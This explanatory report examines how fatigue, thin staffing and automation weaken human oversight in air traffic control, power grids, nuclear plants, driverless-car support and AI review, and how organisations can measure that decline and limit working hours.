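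In August the FAA determined that two other controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). It moved to dismiss them. Up in the Sky's *Na dodelijke crash* (2026) notes that leaving early is common in American towers if a supervisor agrees, and that it remains unclear how much the thin crew contributed to the crash. If the two controllers' shifts ended before 23:37, they would have been gone by then anyway. If their shifts ran later, a third person might have taken over the ground frequency. They could also have helped clear the backlog before the night crew took over.

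Other protections also failed. Red lights at the edge of the runway were on, but the truck did not stop. The airport's surface radar gave no alarm because the truck had no transponder and the system could not distinguish it from nearby vehicles. The NTSB had not finished its investigation in October 2026, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*, so any explanation of how these failures combined is provisional.

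### Sydney, July 2026: a risk score before a near-miss

Two Qantas aircraft almost collided at Sydney Airport on July 27, 2026, after a controller cleared a Boeing 737 to cross a runway on which a turboprop was landing. Reuters reported, based on internal records, that five of the ten controllers on duty had a high fatigue-risk rating, one had a medium rating, one had a low rating and three had no flagged risk (Oladipo, 2026, *Sydney airport near-miss involved controllers flagged as high-fatigue risk, records show*). Of the three controllers directly involved, two were rated high and one medium.

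The ratings are estimates that an automated system calculates from workload, schedules and similar factors. The system does not measure whether anyone is tired, so it can overestimate or underestimate a controller's fatigue. A controller with an easy roster, for example, may have been up all night with a sick child.

The link between the ratings and the near-miss is also weaker than it looks. Five of the ten people were rated high, so three controllers picked at random would include at least two rated high half the time, and all three would be rated medium or high one time in six. The ratings of the three people involved therefore add little to the fact that the whole shift looked tired.

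A more useful comparison would be with shifts on which nothing went wrong. If five high ratings were normal at Sydney that winter, a near-miss on such a shift would be no surprise even if fatigue had no effect, but if they were rare, there would be more reason to suspect fatigue. Two Australian controllers told Reuters that staff routinely keep working despite high ratings, and the controllers' union said a growing number of shifts carried elevated fatigue risk. This suggests such shifts had become fairly common.

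This was the first of six near-misses at the airport in about a month. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau is investigating all six for common causes. The employer, Airservices Australia, reported unusually high short-term absences in the six weeks to August 28, a period that includes the first incident. Six events are too few for reliable statistics, but investigators could at least compare the ratings on those shifts with those on every other shift in the same months.

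### What an accident can prove

Accident investigations generally lack the comparison that was missing at Sydney, because investigators rarely study shifts that went well with the same crew and schedule. At Reagan National, the supervisor described combined positions as "standard". If the helicopter position was usually combined with another in the evening, investigators of almost any evening accident there would have found it combined, whether or not this caused the accident.

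The NTSB based its finding about the combined positions on where the controller's attention was during those two minutes, not on how often the positions were combined. That is stronger evidence than the mere fact that they were combined at the time. Even so, the NTSB concluded only that a separate controller "might" have given a better warning. To estimate the added risk, researchers would have to compare close calls per hour with the positions combined and with them separate. The tower made that harder when it stopped requiring supervisors to log the change.

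Texas City makes it very plausible that weeks without a day off can contribute to a disaster, and the 2011 incident shows that a controller working successive nights can fall asleep with aircraft approaching. Neither shows how often fatigue causes accidents, or what share of them better rest would prevent. The LaGuardia and Washington collisions also don't prove that fatigue is harmless in control towers, since tired crews may have made other errors that someone caught in time.

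Hindsight makes errors look more obvious than they were. After the Washington collision, everyone knew which two of the 12 aircraft mattered. The controller did not know this beforehand, and relying on pilots to avoid each other by sight had worked many times. The NTSB partly blamed the supervisor's "complacency", a judgement that is much harder to verify than his hours on position, which the tower's records list to the minute. His faulty memory of the traffic may be a sign of inattention, but memories formed around a shocking event are often unreliable.

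People can also be blamed before investigators have explained an accident. Days after the LaGuardia crash, Homendy warned against "pointing fingers at controllers". *'Playing with fire'* (Skores and Muntean, 2026) quoted two experienced observers who disagreed about the decision to combine positions. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the NTSB, expected investigators to name combined positions as a contributing factor and argued that a tower should have enough staff for its worst evening. Harvey Scolnick, a retired controller, thought combining them had not been a terrible decision and called the crash a freak accident. Dismissing the two controllers who left early punishes a breach of the rules but doesn't settle that disagreement. It could also make other controllers less willing to tell investigators what really happens on a quiet night.

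ABC News' *Deadly DC plane crash was years in the making* (2025) reports that Clark Allen, a manager of the Washington tower, told the NTSB's hearing that he thought the accident had happened years earlier, not that night. His remark is a fair warning against concentrating on the last two minutes. But investigators who look far enough back will find strained resources and ignored warnings in almost any large organisation, including those that have had no accident.

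### Thin shifts and understaffed facilities

A small crew on the night of an accident is not always the result of a staffing shortage, though news reports often treat it as proof of one. Reagan National's tower was authorised to have 28 certified controllers and had 25 available to work, or 89%. LaGuardia had 33 controllers against a target of 37, also 89%, with seven more in training. Both towers were below full strength, but the vacancies did not determine how many people were at the desks on the night of each accident. At Reagan National, three certified controllers were on a break, and a supervisor could have called on one of them. At LaGuardia, the schedule called for two people on a night shift, so a full roster of 37 might have made no difference.

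In Sydney, ten controllers were on duty, which was not obviously too few, but many of them may have been short of rest because they had been covering for absent colleagues. The staff shortage may have caused fatigue even though every position was filled. At Texas City, the refinery normally assigned one console operator to three units, so he was short-handed even without a vacancy.

The Washington supervisor had enough controllers to separate the two positions but did not, so hiring more would not have changed his decision. The tower has since become shorter of staff. By January 2026 it was authorised to have 30 certified controllers but had 20 available to work, plus several trainees. A supervisor there may now find it harder to provide a separate helicopter controller.

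## Does more automation or AI lighten the load?

Managers who cannot fill every desk can try to give each operator less to do. Software can make routine adjustments, sort alarms and suggest the next step, so that a small crew can cover more equipment. This removes work, but it changes the work that remains. AI systems have also added the job of checking what the software has done.

### What automation takes off the desk

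At a power-grid control desk, software corrects small imbalances every few seconds, which no crew could do by telephone. Operators who make fewer adjustments should have more attention for unusual events, and a control room that needs fewer people should need less overtime.

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. In *Human Factors Engineering*, part of the NRC's review of the design, agency staff found that the extra automation keeps the operators' workload manageable with 12 units running. They added that automation can also create new types of error, both in the software and in how people use it.

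Ranking alarms by importance also helps. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant that had 80 different alarms. Volunteers whose display did not rank the alarms opened more screens than they needed, chose which alarm to tackle by trial and error, and reacted more slowly than those whose display used colour to rank them.

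Most of the volunteers were master's students with an hour's training, whereas an experienced operator may know which alarm matters without colours. Ranking the alarms also had limits. In the hardest exercise, a supervisor told the volunteers to deal only with the reactor alarm, and none managed to ignore the others.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against expecting too much relief from automation. She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators must then watch the automation and take over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

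Operators become worse at spotting problems the longer they monitor a system (the vigilance decrement), so designers add alarms. Operators then have to notice when the alarms stop working, which those in Ohio failed to do before the 2003 blackout. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't check each of the computer's decisions, because it works faster and uses more information than they can, so they can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. If designers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is odd to rely on that judgement to check the computer.

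Automation can also hide a fault while it is still small. Suppose an automatic controller keeps the level in a tank constant by adjusting a feed valve, and the tank begins to leak. The controller opens the valve a little wider every hour, and the level on the operator's screen stays flat. Once the valve is fully open, the level drops fast, and the operator has minutes to diagnose a problem that has been developing all night.

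Bainbridge gave three reasons why the takeover would then go badly:

- Manual skill fades without use. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct. A veteran who has only monitored for years may perform like a novice, and will find it hard to tell whether the plant or their own clumsy adjustment is causing the trouble.
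- Knowledge of how the plant behaves comes from using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were living off skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have.
- An operator needs a current picture of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has no such time.

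It follows that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her argument doesn't show that automation makes a plant less safe overall. Suppose a hypothetical plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators mishandle 1% of them, or one a year. Automation then handles 90 of the upsets perfectly and leaves the operators the ten hardest. If the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 5% of those, the plant has one failure every two years instead of one a year, even though the operators are five times as likely to mishandle an upset that reaches them. In this example, automation makes the plant less safe only if the operators' failure rate rises above 10%, or if the software makes enough mistakes to cancel the gain.

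The effect on operators' wellbeing is also mixed. Bainbridge described the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to build the skills the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual. But she also cited a preliminary 1979 study in which operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through good automation. Stress was higher where the process changed quickly and operators often had to take actions they could not make directly at the interface. Good automation may therefore be better for operators than a badly designed manual system.

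### When the software gives advice

Newer tools recommend actions as well as sort alarms. One group in the formaldehyde experiment had an AI system that suggested how to respond, alongside the written procedures on their screen. Several volunteers did not notice its suggestions at first, and some skipped steps while following them. Others used the procedures instead, or turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to read the procedures.

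The volunteers who tried to follow both sources sometimes thought the two conflicted. Amazu and colleagues observed that this made the volunteers perform worse and trust the AI less, and that they then stopped using it. Bainbridge had cited a similar result from 1980, in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Advice reduces the load only if the operator is willing to rely on it, and a responsible operator who is willing to do so may stop checking it.

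The experiment lasted two hours, including training, so it could not show whether the tool would be more helpful or more confusing to a tired crew on its third night.

Remote operation in mining has had mixed effects as well. In one underground mine, people who supervised automated equipment from a control room differed in how mentally demanding they found the work. They relied on both the system's displays and conversations with crews underground, so Wi-Fi dropouts and inconsistent handovers left gaps in what they knew. They also had less contact with those crews and with supervisors than before, and some felt isolated. Isolation matters for safety too, because a phone call was enough to restore the performance of Mackworth's observers.

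### Three operators for twelve reactors

Small modular reactors test how far a crew can shrink. The NRC wrote the American rule on crew size in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island and with large reactors in mind. The rule sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. It does not cover a plant with 12 reactors, but one of its footnotes implies six operators for three reactors run from the same room, or two per reactor. NuScale proposed three operators for up to 12 reactors, or as few as one for every four. The company also wanted to do without a separate shift technical advisor, an engineer the NRC had required after Three Mile Island to help the crew in an emergency.

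*NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes how NuScale supported its plan. The company first tested crews of six in a simulator, then repeated the tests with crews of three. Two crews went through three demanding scenarios, including faults in several reactors at once and the loss of many displays. Observers recorded task times, workload and how well the crews understood the situation. The crews met every criterion.

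If each crew ran all three scenarios, there were six successes. A crew that failed one such scenario in ten would still pass six in a row 53% of the time, so the test could expose a very unsafe staffing plan but could easily miss a moderately risky one. The committee also considered the plant's design. In the accidents that the designers had to plan for, nobody needs to do anything for 72 hours, and operators can easily shut a reactor down and leave it to cool by itself. Because the plant is safe without its operators, their loss of practice matters less. The design is close to Bainbridge's solution, which was to shut down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap.

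The scenarios were also chosen for their high workload, so they cannot show how alert three people would be at 04:00 after eight quiet hours. The committee warned that operators might become complacent and over-confident in the computerised interface. It wanted drills to cover partial, confusing interface failures as well as complete ones, and it wanted extra engineering help on site while the first plant starts up. The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021, with conditions, for use in future licence applications.

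A smaller crew is less able to absorb turnover. In the earlier three-desk example, losing two of the 15 operators on a full roster left each of the others with about 24 extra shifts a year. On the same assumptions, a crew of six needs about 30 operators, and losing two would leave each of the others with about half as many extra shifts. Halving the crew halves the number of people to recruit and train, but each resignation then adds about twice as many shifts for each remaining operator.

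The NRC now expects applicants to propose a crew and prove that it is large enough. In March 2026 the agency approved Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional. Companies that choose the older rules still need an exemption for a crew like NuScale's. Part 53's staffing section, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires applicants to show how the number and qualifications of their staff will keep the plant safe, and the NRC must approve the plan.

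The Code of Federal Regulations requires an applicant to back its crew size with human-factors analysis if the plant needs its operators' help to get through an accident. For other plants, the applicant must show that it will always have enough operators to monitor the fuelled reactors continuously. In both kinds of plant, operators must be able to shut a reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

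NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that the old fixed operator numbers could be too high or too low for a new design. The guidance has reviewers check how many reactors each operator is responsible for, and it allows for plans in which one room controls several sites. Reviewers should also consider whether a plant needs enough licensed staff for five rotating crews, as large reactors do. Five three-person crews would take 15 people, the same full roster as in the three-desk room.

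The NRC may go further for the smallest reactors. In May 2026 it proposed another set of rules, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which would support autonomous operation, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) describe long spells of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in mental demand. Crews already see this pattern in today's plants, and the psychologists expect new reactors to make it stronger. Operators with several similar units in front of them can also act on the wrong one. The psychologists distinguish plants where operators can do little except shut the reactor down from highly autonomous plants where people are still expected to step in when something unforeseen happens, which is the arrangement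 Bainbridge warned about.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless cars also depend on remote assistants, who look at what a car's sensors show and advise it when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a confusing set of roadworks. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator of such cars, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time (Waymo, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that its fleet was about 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant on duty.

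Waymo's assistants advise the cars but don't drive them, and the cars' software largely determines when help is needed, so a ratio of 43 cars to one assistant doesn't mean that each assistant watches 43 cars. An assistant's workload depends on how often the cars ask for help. If, for example, each request takes a minute and each car makes one every four hours, an assistant is busy for about 11 minutes an hour. At one request per car per hour, that rises to 43 minutes. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and 300 cars asked for help at once, each assistant would have a queue of four or five.

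In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a simulation study, remote operators took longer to attend to requests as they became responsible for more vehicles. The delay also depended heavily on the controls, with other vehicles waiting longer when operators had to steer a car's path in detail than when they could pick from planned routes. With four vehicles, some operators coped much better than others. The study measured delay, not fatigue, and a company's good average response time could still hide tired staff.

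There is little public information about how tired the assistants are. Waymo checks their driving records, criminal history, colour vision and spatial recognition, and tests them for drugs, but none of these checks would show that someone had slept only four hours. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. This could reduce night work, because 03:00 in Arizona is 18:00 in Manila. But if staff in both countries are on duty at all hours, some in the Philippines work through the night to help with American daytime traffic.

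A remote assistant's mistake could affect how a car drives. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) questioned seven companies, and all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff argue that an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry and plans legislation on assistants' qualifications and location.

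### Reviewing what AI produces

Other overseers judge an AI system's output instead of supervising a machine. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrate on borderline cases or pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Picking enjoyable tests shows how motivation can weaken oversight, since those are not necessarily the ones the AI got wrong. Faas and colleagues studied small groups for a few hours, so their results describe people's first reactions to this work, and the effects might be worse after a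 year.

They also cite four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Fatigue undermines overseers' control over their own actions, and the cynicism of burnout undermines their intention to do the job properly. A company could therefore give its reviewers good software and full authority and still have poor oversight by the end of a long day.

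Reviewers of AI agents have more to check. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Many stop to ask a person to approve an action. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and a careful check takes one minute. Checking one agent's requests then takes 100 minutes a day, and checking five agents' requests takes more than eight hours. A reviewer with ten agents and an eight-hour day has under 30 seconds for each request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures to plan for.

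Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. The paper draws on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main support | Measured in people overseeing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests | Research on experienced developers using coding agents | Yes |
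| The work is dull, and reviewers grow distant from the code | Developers' own accounts | Partly |
| Users stop paying close attention to what they approve | Early reports on the use of agents | Partly |
| People lose the skills they need to check the work | Bainbridge, automation research and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing | Mostly borrowed |
| People who only watch lose situation awareness and take over badly | Older research on automation | Borrowed |
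| Agents produce more steps than anyone can review | Reasoning from how agents work | No |

The borrowed claims may be right, but pilots and process operators watch systems that rarely fail, whereas someone reviewing an agent's code may find a mistake every few minutes, which should make it easier to stay alert and keep their skills up. The comparison with control rooms fits best where agents are reliable and the reviewer approves hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one.

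The term "approval fatigue", which Mitchell and colleagues use for inattentive approval, can also be misleading, because tiredness is only one possible cause. A reviewer may also click "yes" because she has learned that the requests are nearly always harmless, or because she has only 30 seconds to decide, and rest would not help with either of those.

The best figures on fatigue among people who work with AI come from a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). About 14% of those who used AI had experienced mental fatigue that the researchers call "brain fry", and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and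 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026).

These are people's own ratings from one survey, so those who did the most overseeing may just have had more demanding jobs. Axios quotes one of the researchers, Julie Bedard, as saying the team had noticed the problem in people whom others saw as very high performers, and such people may take on more of every kind of work. Mental fatigue after a day of checking is also not the same as burnout, and the survey cannot show whether the fatigue would go away after a weekend off.

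The survey measured only whether workers intended to quit, not whether they did. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. At most about 210 people reported brain fry, so the true gap could be roughly 2 to 16 percentage points. Even if brain fry caused the whole nine-point gap, it would raise the share of all AI users who intend to quit by only a little over one point, because few of them have it. The effect could be much larger in a team whose whole job is to approve what AI agents do.

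## How can weakening oversight be seen before an accident?

Managers who lose staff or add software need to know whether the remaining operators still catch problems. A crew can get much worse at this without any change in the number of incidents, the most obvious measure.

### Why incident counts mislead

Serious incidents are too rare to show a trend. Fewer than 1% of American runway incursions fall into the two most serious categories, and the National Academies' *Facility Staffing and Safety* (2025) warns that such events may be too few to give meaningful results. Changes in definitions can also make figures from different periods hard to compare. The committee suggested that the FAA also count milder incursions and the reports that controllers and pilots file. This would give larger numbers, but many of those reports are voluntary.

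Near misses seem to offer even more data. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites a 1929 theory that 300 of them lie behind every major accident. But the number reported can fall while the number that occur rises. Suppose a control room has 40 near misses in a year and its crews report 60% of them, or 24. If it has 60 the next year and tired or cynical crews report 35%, or 21, the count falls although near misses have risen by half.

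Evidence that worn-down crews report less is mixed. In *Burnout among healthcare providers and its association with patient safety management*, staff with burnout were more reluctant to voice concerns about patients' safety. In *Nurse Burnout and Patient Safety Outcomes*, Halbesleben, Wakefield and colleagues (2008) expected to find the same among nurses at an American veterans' hospital. Nurses with more burnout thought the hospital less safe, but burnout was not associated with reporting events. Staff may find it easier to leave a near miss unreported if nobody else noticed it.

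### Signs in the schedule

Schedules and payroll records can show staffing strain without depending on anyone's willingness to report it. According to the FAA panel, a short-staffed air traffic facility uses overtime, lengthens runs of working days, postpones training, combines positions and has supervisors handle traffic. Managers can substitute one of these measures for another, so a falling overtime share may mean only that they are combining positions more often.

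**Overtime share** can also rise because of poor scheduling, as at Columbus Tower, and an average doesn't show who works the hours. At the nine American facilities with the most long pay periods, the National Academies counted 420 controllers who had worked at least 96 hours in a two-week pay period. About a third had done so in five or fewer pay periods over nine months, but 109 had done so in more than ten, which is over half of the periods. A count of controllers who often work such hours is therefore a clearer warning than a facility's average.

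A count of **consecutive days worked** can identify people who get no day off, but it doesn't show what time they work. One controller in the FAA panel's records worked every day of January 2024, starting about 3.4 hours earlier each day. This put the controller on a 20.6-hour day, which the body clock cannot follow. Someone who worked just as many days but always started at 09:00 could sleep well every night.

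**Gaps between planned and actual schedules** show how much a control room relies on last-minute cover. Storms and flu outbreaks also widen them, so one bad month means little. A small gap can be just as misleading, because a facility could follow its plan exactly and still exhaust its staff. American facilities publish schedules at least 28 days ahead, and most controllers' fixed rotations already include planned overtime.

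Combined positions are normal on quiet nights, so hours spent combined are hard to interpret without the traffic handled in those hours. The National Academies suggest also counting how often controllers work more than two hours without a break. Either measure requires supervisors to log each change.

### Signs from the staff

**Years of experience** are best counted shift by shift, because a control room may average ten years' service even if its veterans all work days and newcomers run the nights. Long service is also an imperfect guide to expertise.

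**Sick leave** records at the FAA don't separate fatigue from illness, and a controller who feels too tired to work may instead take annual leave or ask for duties away from traffic. The panel suggested a separate leave category for fatigue. Even then, low numbers could be a bad sign, because controllers may be least willing to declare themselves unfit where crews are smallest. On a night shift with two controllers, one who does so leaves the other alone.

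**Resignations** are a clear sign but a late one, and in a small team their number varies widely by chance. If each of 15 operators has a 5% chance of leaving in a year, nobody leaves in 46% of years and two or more leave in 17%. Even if the chance doubles to 10%, nobody leaves in 21% of years. Managers could instead ask operators whether they intend to leave. People often form that intention before they resign, though many who think of leaving stay.

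**Burnout surveys** may give earlier warning. But in a room of 15 people, age or length of service can identify a respondent, and the operators with the most to complain about may not reply. Montgomery and colleagues argue for averaging scores across a team because the average reflects shared conditions, such as workload and staffing. A high average is a reason to examine those conditions, but it doesn't show that the team is missing warnings.

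### Signs at the desk

Measures of the work itself reflect oversight quality more directly. Many control systems record when an alarm sounds and when the operator acknowledges it. Managers should look at the slowest responses, because sleep loss causes occasional lapses more than a steady slowing. If an operator acknowledges 19 alarms in 10 seconds each and the twentieth in 130, the median is still 10 seconds.

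Acknowledging an alarm doesn't prove that the operator understood it, and a quick response may just be a habit of silencing the noise. Response times also lengthen when several alarms sound together. A fair comparison uses the same type of alarm at the same hour, with similar numbers of other alarms. Alarm response data don't cover warnings that come without an alarm.

Instructors can use simulators to score each part of oversight separately. Adams and Murchison, in *Human Reliability Analysis in the Electric Grid Domain*, write that grid operators restoring power after an unexpected outage can get the cause wrong, choose the wrong strategy, or carry out the right strategy badly. In planned work, where operators follow a procedure, mistakes in carrying it out are more common. A falling score for diagnosis might therefore point to a loss of experience, even if crews follow procedures as well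 as ever.

The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to estimate grid operators' error rates the way the nuclear industry does, so a grid company may be able to compare its results only with its own past ones. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, so they may perform well there at 10:00 even if they would perform badly at their desks at 04:00.

### How many test signals does it take?

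A control room could avoid this problem by planting test signals during ordinary shifts, such as a false reading that drifts slowly upwards, and recording how many the crew catches. Suppose the room's managers want to know whether detection has fallen from 90% to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a change that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). The number of signals needed in each period is roughly

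n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.75)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary at random, and the last bracket is the size of the fall. The result is 97, and a slightly more cautious formula gives 100. The table repeats the calculation for other falls and compares the results with a room that has four real events a year.

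| Detection falls from 90% to | Signals needed in each period | Years to collect them from real events |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 | 170 |
| 80% | about 200 | 50 |
| 75% | about 100 | 25 |
| 60% | about 30 | 8 |

Real events are too rare to show that oversight is weakening, because in any single year a weaker crew could have the better record. With four events a year, a crew that detects 90% of them will still miss at least one in about a third of years, while a crew that detects 75% will catch all four in almost a third of years.

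Planted signals make the comparison possible, but only for the room as a whole. At one signal per 12-hour shift, 100 signals take 50 days, or 100 days if only night shifts are tested. An operator who works 144 shifts a year would need more than eight months to receive 100 signals, and another eight for the second period. If a few people receive most of the signals, the room needs more than 100, because those people's results are weak evidence of how their colleagues perform.

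Testing a crew with a planted fault every shift may make it more alert than it would be while waiting months for a real one, because people report more signals when they expect them to be frequent. Managers also need to record responses when there is no fault, to distinguish a crew that has become reluctant to act from one that no longer notices signals. The software must reveal the test before anyone shuts down a pump or disconnects a line because of it.

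### What a fatigue score means

Mathematical fatigue models estimate fatigue from a roster. The user enters the start and end of each shift, and some models also accept a record of actual sleep, commuting time or whether someone is a morning person. Without a sleep record, the model estimates when a typical person on that roster would sleep. The model raises its estimate of the need for sleep with every hour awake and lowers it with every hour asleep, takes account of the body clock, and gives a fatigue score for each point in the shift.

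These scores are most useful for comparing rosters. IATA's *Applications of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025), guidance from the airlines' trade association, explains that the models capture trends in fatigue better than absolute levels of risk. A scheduler can use the models to see whether a later start before a run of nights would help. A high score is much weaker evidence of how tired a particular person is.

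A model that uses only the roster cannot account for someone sleeping three hours instead of six. Even with accurate sleep records, predictions for individuals would be uncertain, because people differ in how badly lost sleep affects them. If a high score means that 30% of people on such a roster would be seriously sleepy at 04:00, a crew of ten with high scores probably includes about three sleepy people, but the score doesn't identify them. This is why the Sydney ratings could not show that any particular controller was tired.

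Biomathematical fatigue models also have no natural cut-off between safe and unsafe, and none defines an acceptable level of fatigue. Developers have often built them on data from students or military personnel. IATA notes that a level acceptable for spraying crops might be unacceptable for flying an airliner, so each organisation has to test any limit in its own operations. IATA's *Uses and Limitations of Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (2025) adds that nobody should use a model alone to decide whether someone may work. *Using Biomathematical Models to Assess Rosters for Fatigue*, from the British rail body RSSB, warns that misusing the models can harm workers' safety, livelihoods and families.

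A low score from a fatigue model doesn't rule out risk either. Adjusted for how many people are at work, accidents and injuries peak around midnight, hours before sleepiness does, and nobody knows why. The models also leave out the effects of years of shift work, which IATA thinks probably account for most of the added accident risk. *The next generation of fatigue prediction models* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviews newer models that try to adjust to the individual and use live data. These may bring the score closer to the person's actual fatigue.

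### Testing the operator directly

Wearable devices and short reaction-time tests measure the person instead of the roster. In the study that included the 2012 survey of controllers, NASA had some of them wear wrist devices that recorded sleep, keep sleep logs and take alertness tests several times a shift. According to AVweb's *FAA Withheld Data On Controller Fatigue*, 76% of these controllers worked schedules that led to chronic fatigue. Using such measurements to judge a schedule is sound, because errors about individuals matter less.

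It is hard to tell before a shift whether an operator is too tired to work. The National Academies note that short alertness tests miss some tired people and fail some rested ones, and that wearables need more development before they can measure fatigue reliably. For example, operators might be impaired at the start of 50 in every 1,000 shifts, and a test might catch 80% of them but also fail 10% of fit operators. The test would then fail 40 impaired operators and 95 fit ones, and miss ten impaired ones. About 70% of the operators sent home would be fit to work, and their colleagues would have to cover the shifts on overtime.

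A test at the start of a shift can also miss fatigue that appears hours later, as the Friday tests of sleep-deprived volunteers showed. An experienced supervisor who sees a colleague struggling at 04:00 may detect fatigue better than either device.

### Trust and confidential reporting

All these measures depend on operators' cooperation but can also undermine it. An operator who thinks she will lose her licence over a slow response has a reason to silence alarms quickly, leave a wristband at home or stop admitting mistakes. Montgomery and colleagues make the related point that targets can tempt staff not to report minor harm once managers start judging them by the numbers. Measuring a whole room instead of each person, and telling crews beforehand about planted signals, would probably do less damage to cooperation.

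Operators also need to see the results of the studies they take part in. The FAA refused to release NASA's study of controller fatigue, even after a freedom of information request, according to Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015). The Associated Press obtained a draft dated December 2011, and the FAA put the report online only in August 2015, hours after the AP's story. A third of the controllers surveyed had called fatigue a "high" or "extreme" safety risk. Controllers who had worn the devices and taken the tests had good reason to hesitate to volunteer again.

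Confidential reporting requires less of operators, because they choose what to tell. Under the FAA's voluntary programme, controllers who report their own errors escape punishment except for certain egregious violations. Unlike radar records, their reports can explain why something went wrong, including that a person was exhausted or working two positions. But the FAA panel found a weakness in how the programme handles fatigue. Controllers who declare themselves too tired to work are asked to file a report within 24 hours, and a committee can reject it if it decides that they knew, or should have known, that they were breaking a rule. They could then be punished, so some may prefer to work tired without saying so.

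Another weakness was that the forms had no question about controllers' schedules, as Lowy reported for the Associated Press in 2014. Lowy also reported that controllers were sometimes too busy to file. Without the schedule, an error report is of little use for finding links between shift work and controllers' errors, which researchers had been looking for in existing databases since at least *The Role of Shift Work and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control* (Della Rocco, 1999).

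The number of reports also depends on how actively an organisation asks for them. Montgomery and colleagues describe a scheme in Welsh hospitals in which reports of suspected drug side effects rose by about 81% after training and publicity.

Managers could measure willingness to report by checking reports against an automatic record. The FAA already has a system that searches radar data for risky situations, including those that break no rule. If it found 50 such situations at a facility and controllers had reported 40 of them, the reporting rate would be 80%. A fall to 25 out of 50 the next year would show that controllers were speaking up less.

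## Which rules and remedies work?

Managers can help a worn-down crew by giving people more rest, adding staff or reducing the workload. Regulators can require any of these, but the rules differ greatly between industries. In 2026, an operator at an American nuclear reactor works under detailed legal limits on hours, while the grid dispatcher who routes the reactor's power may have no such limits.

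### Hour limits by industry

The American rule for nuclear plants is the most detailed. According to eCFR's *Work hours*, the government's online text as of July 2026, an operator may work at most 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. Operators must have at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew is switching schedules, and a 34-hour break in every nine-day period.

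The plant must also limit hours over longer periods. It can give everyone a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average to 54 hours a week over periods of up to six weeks. For operators on 12-hour shifts the two limits are equivalent, since 2.5 days off a week leave 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours. The averaging option dates from 2011. According to the Federal Register (2011), the industry's trade association had asked for a 54-hour average over a calendar quarter. That would have let someone work nine 72-hour weeks out of 13 if they worked very little in the other four. A six-week period allows at most four 72-hour weeks.

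The rule is looser when a reactor shuts down for refuelling. For the first 60 days, operators working on the outage need only three days off in every 15, which allows about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts.

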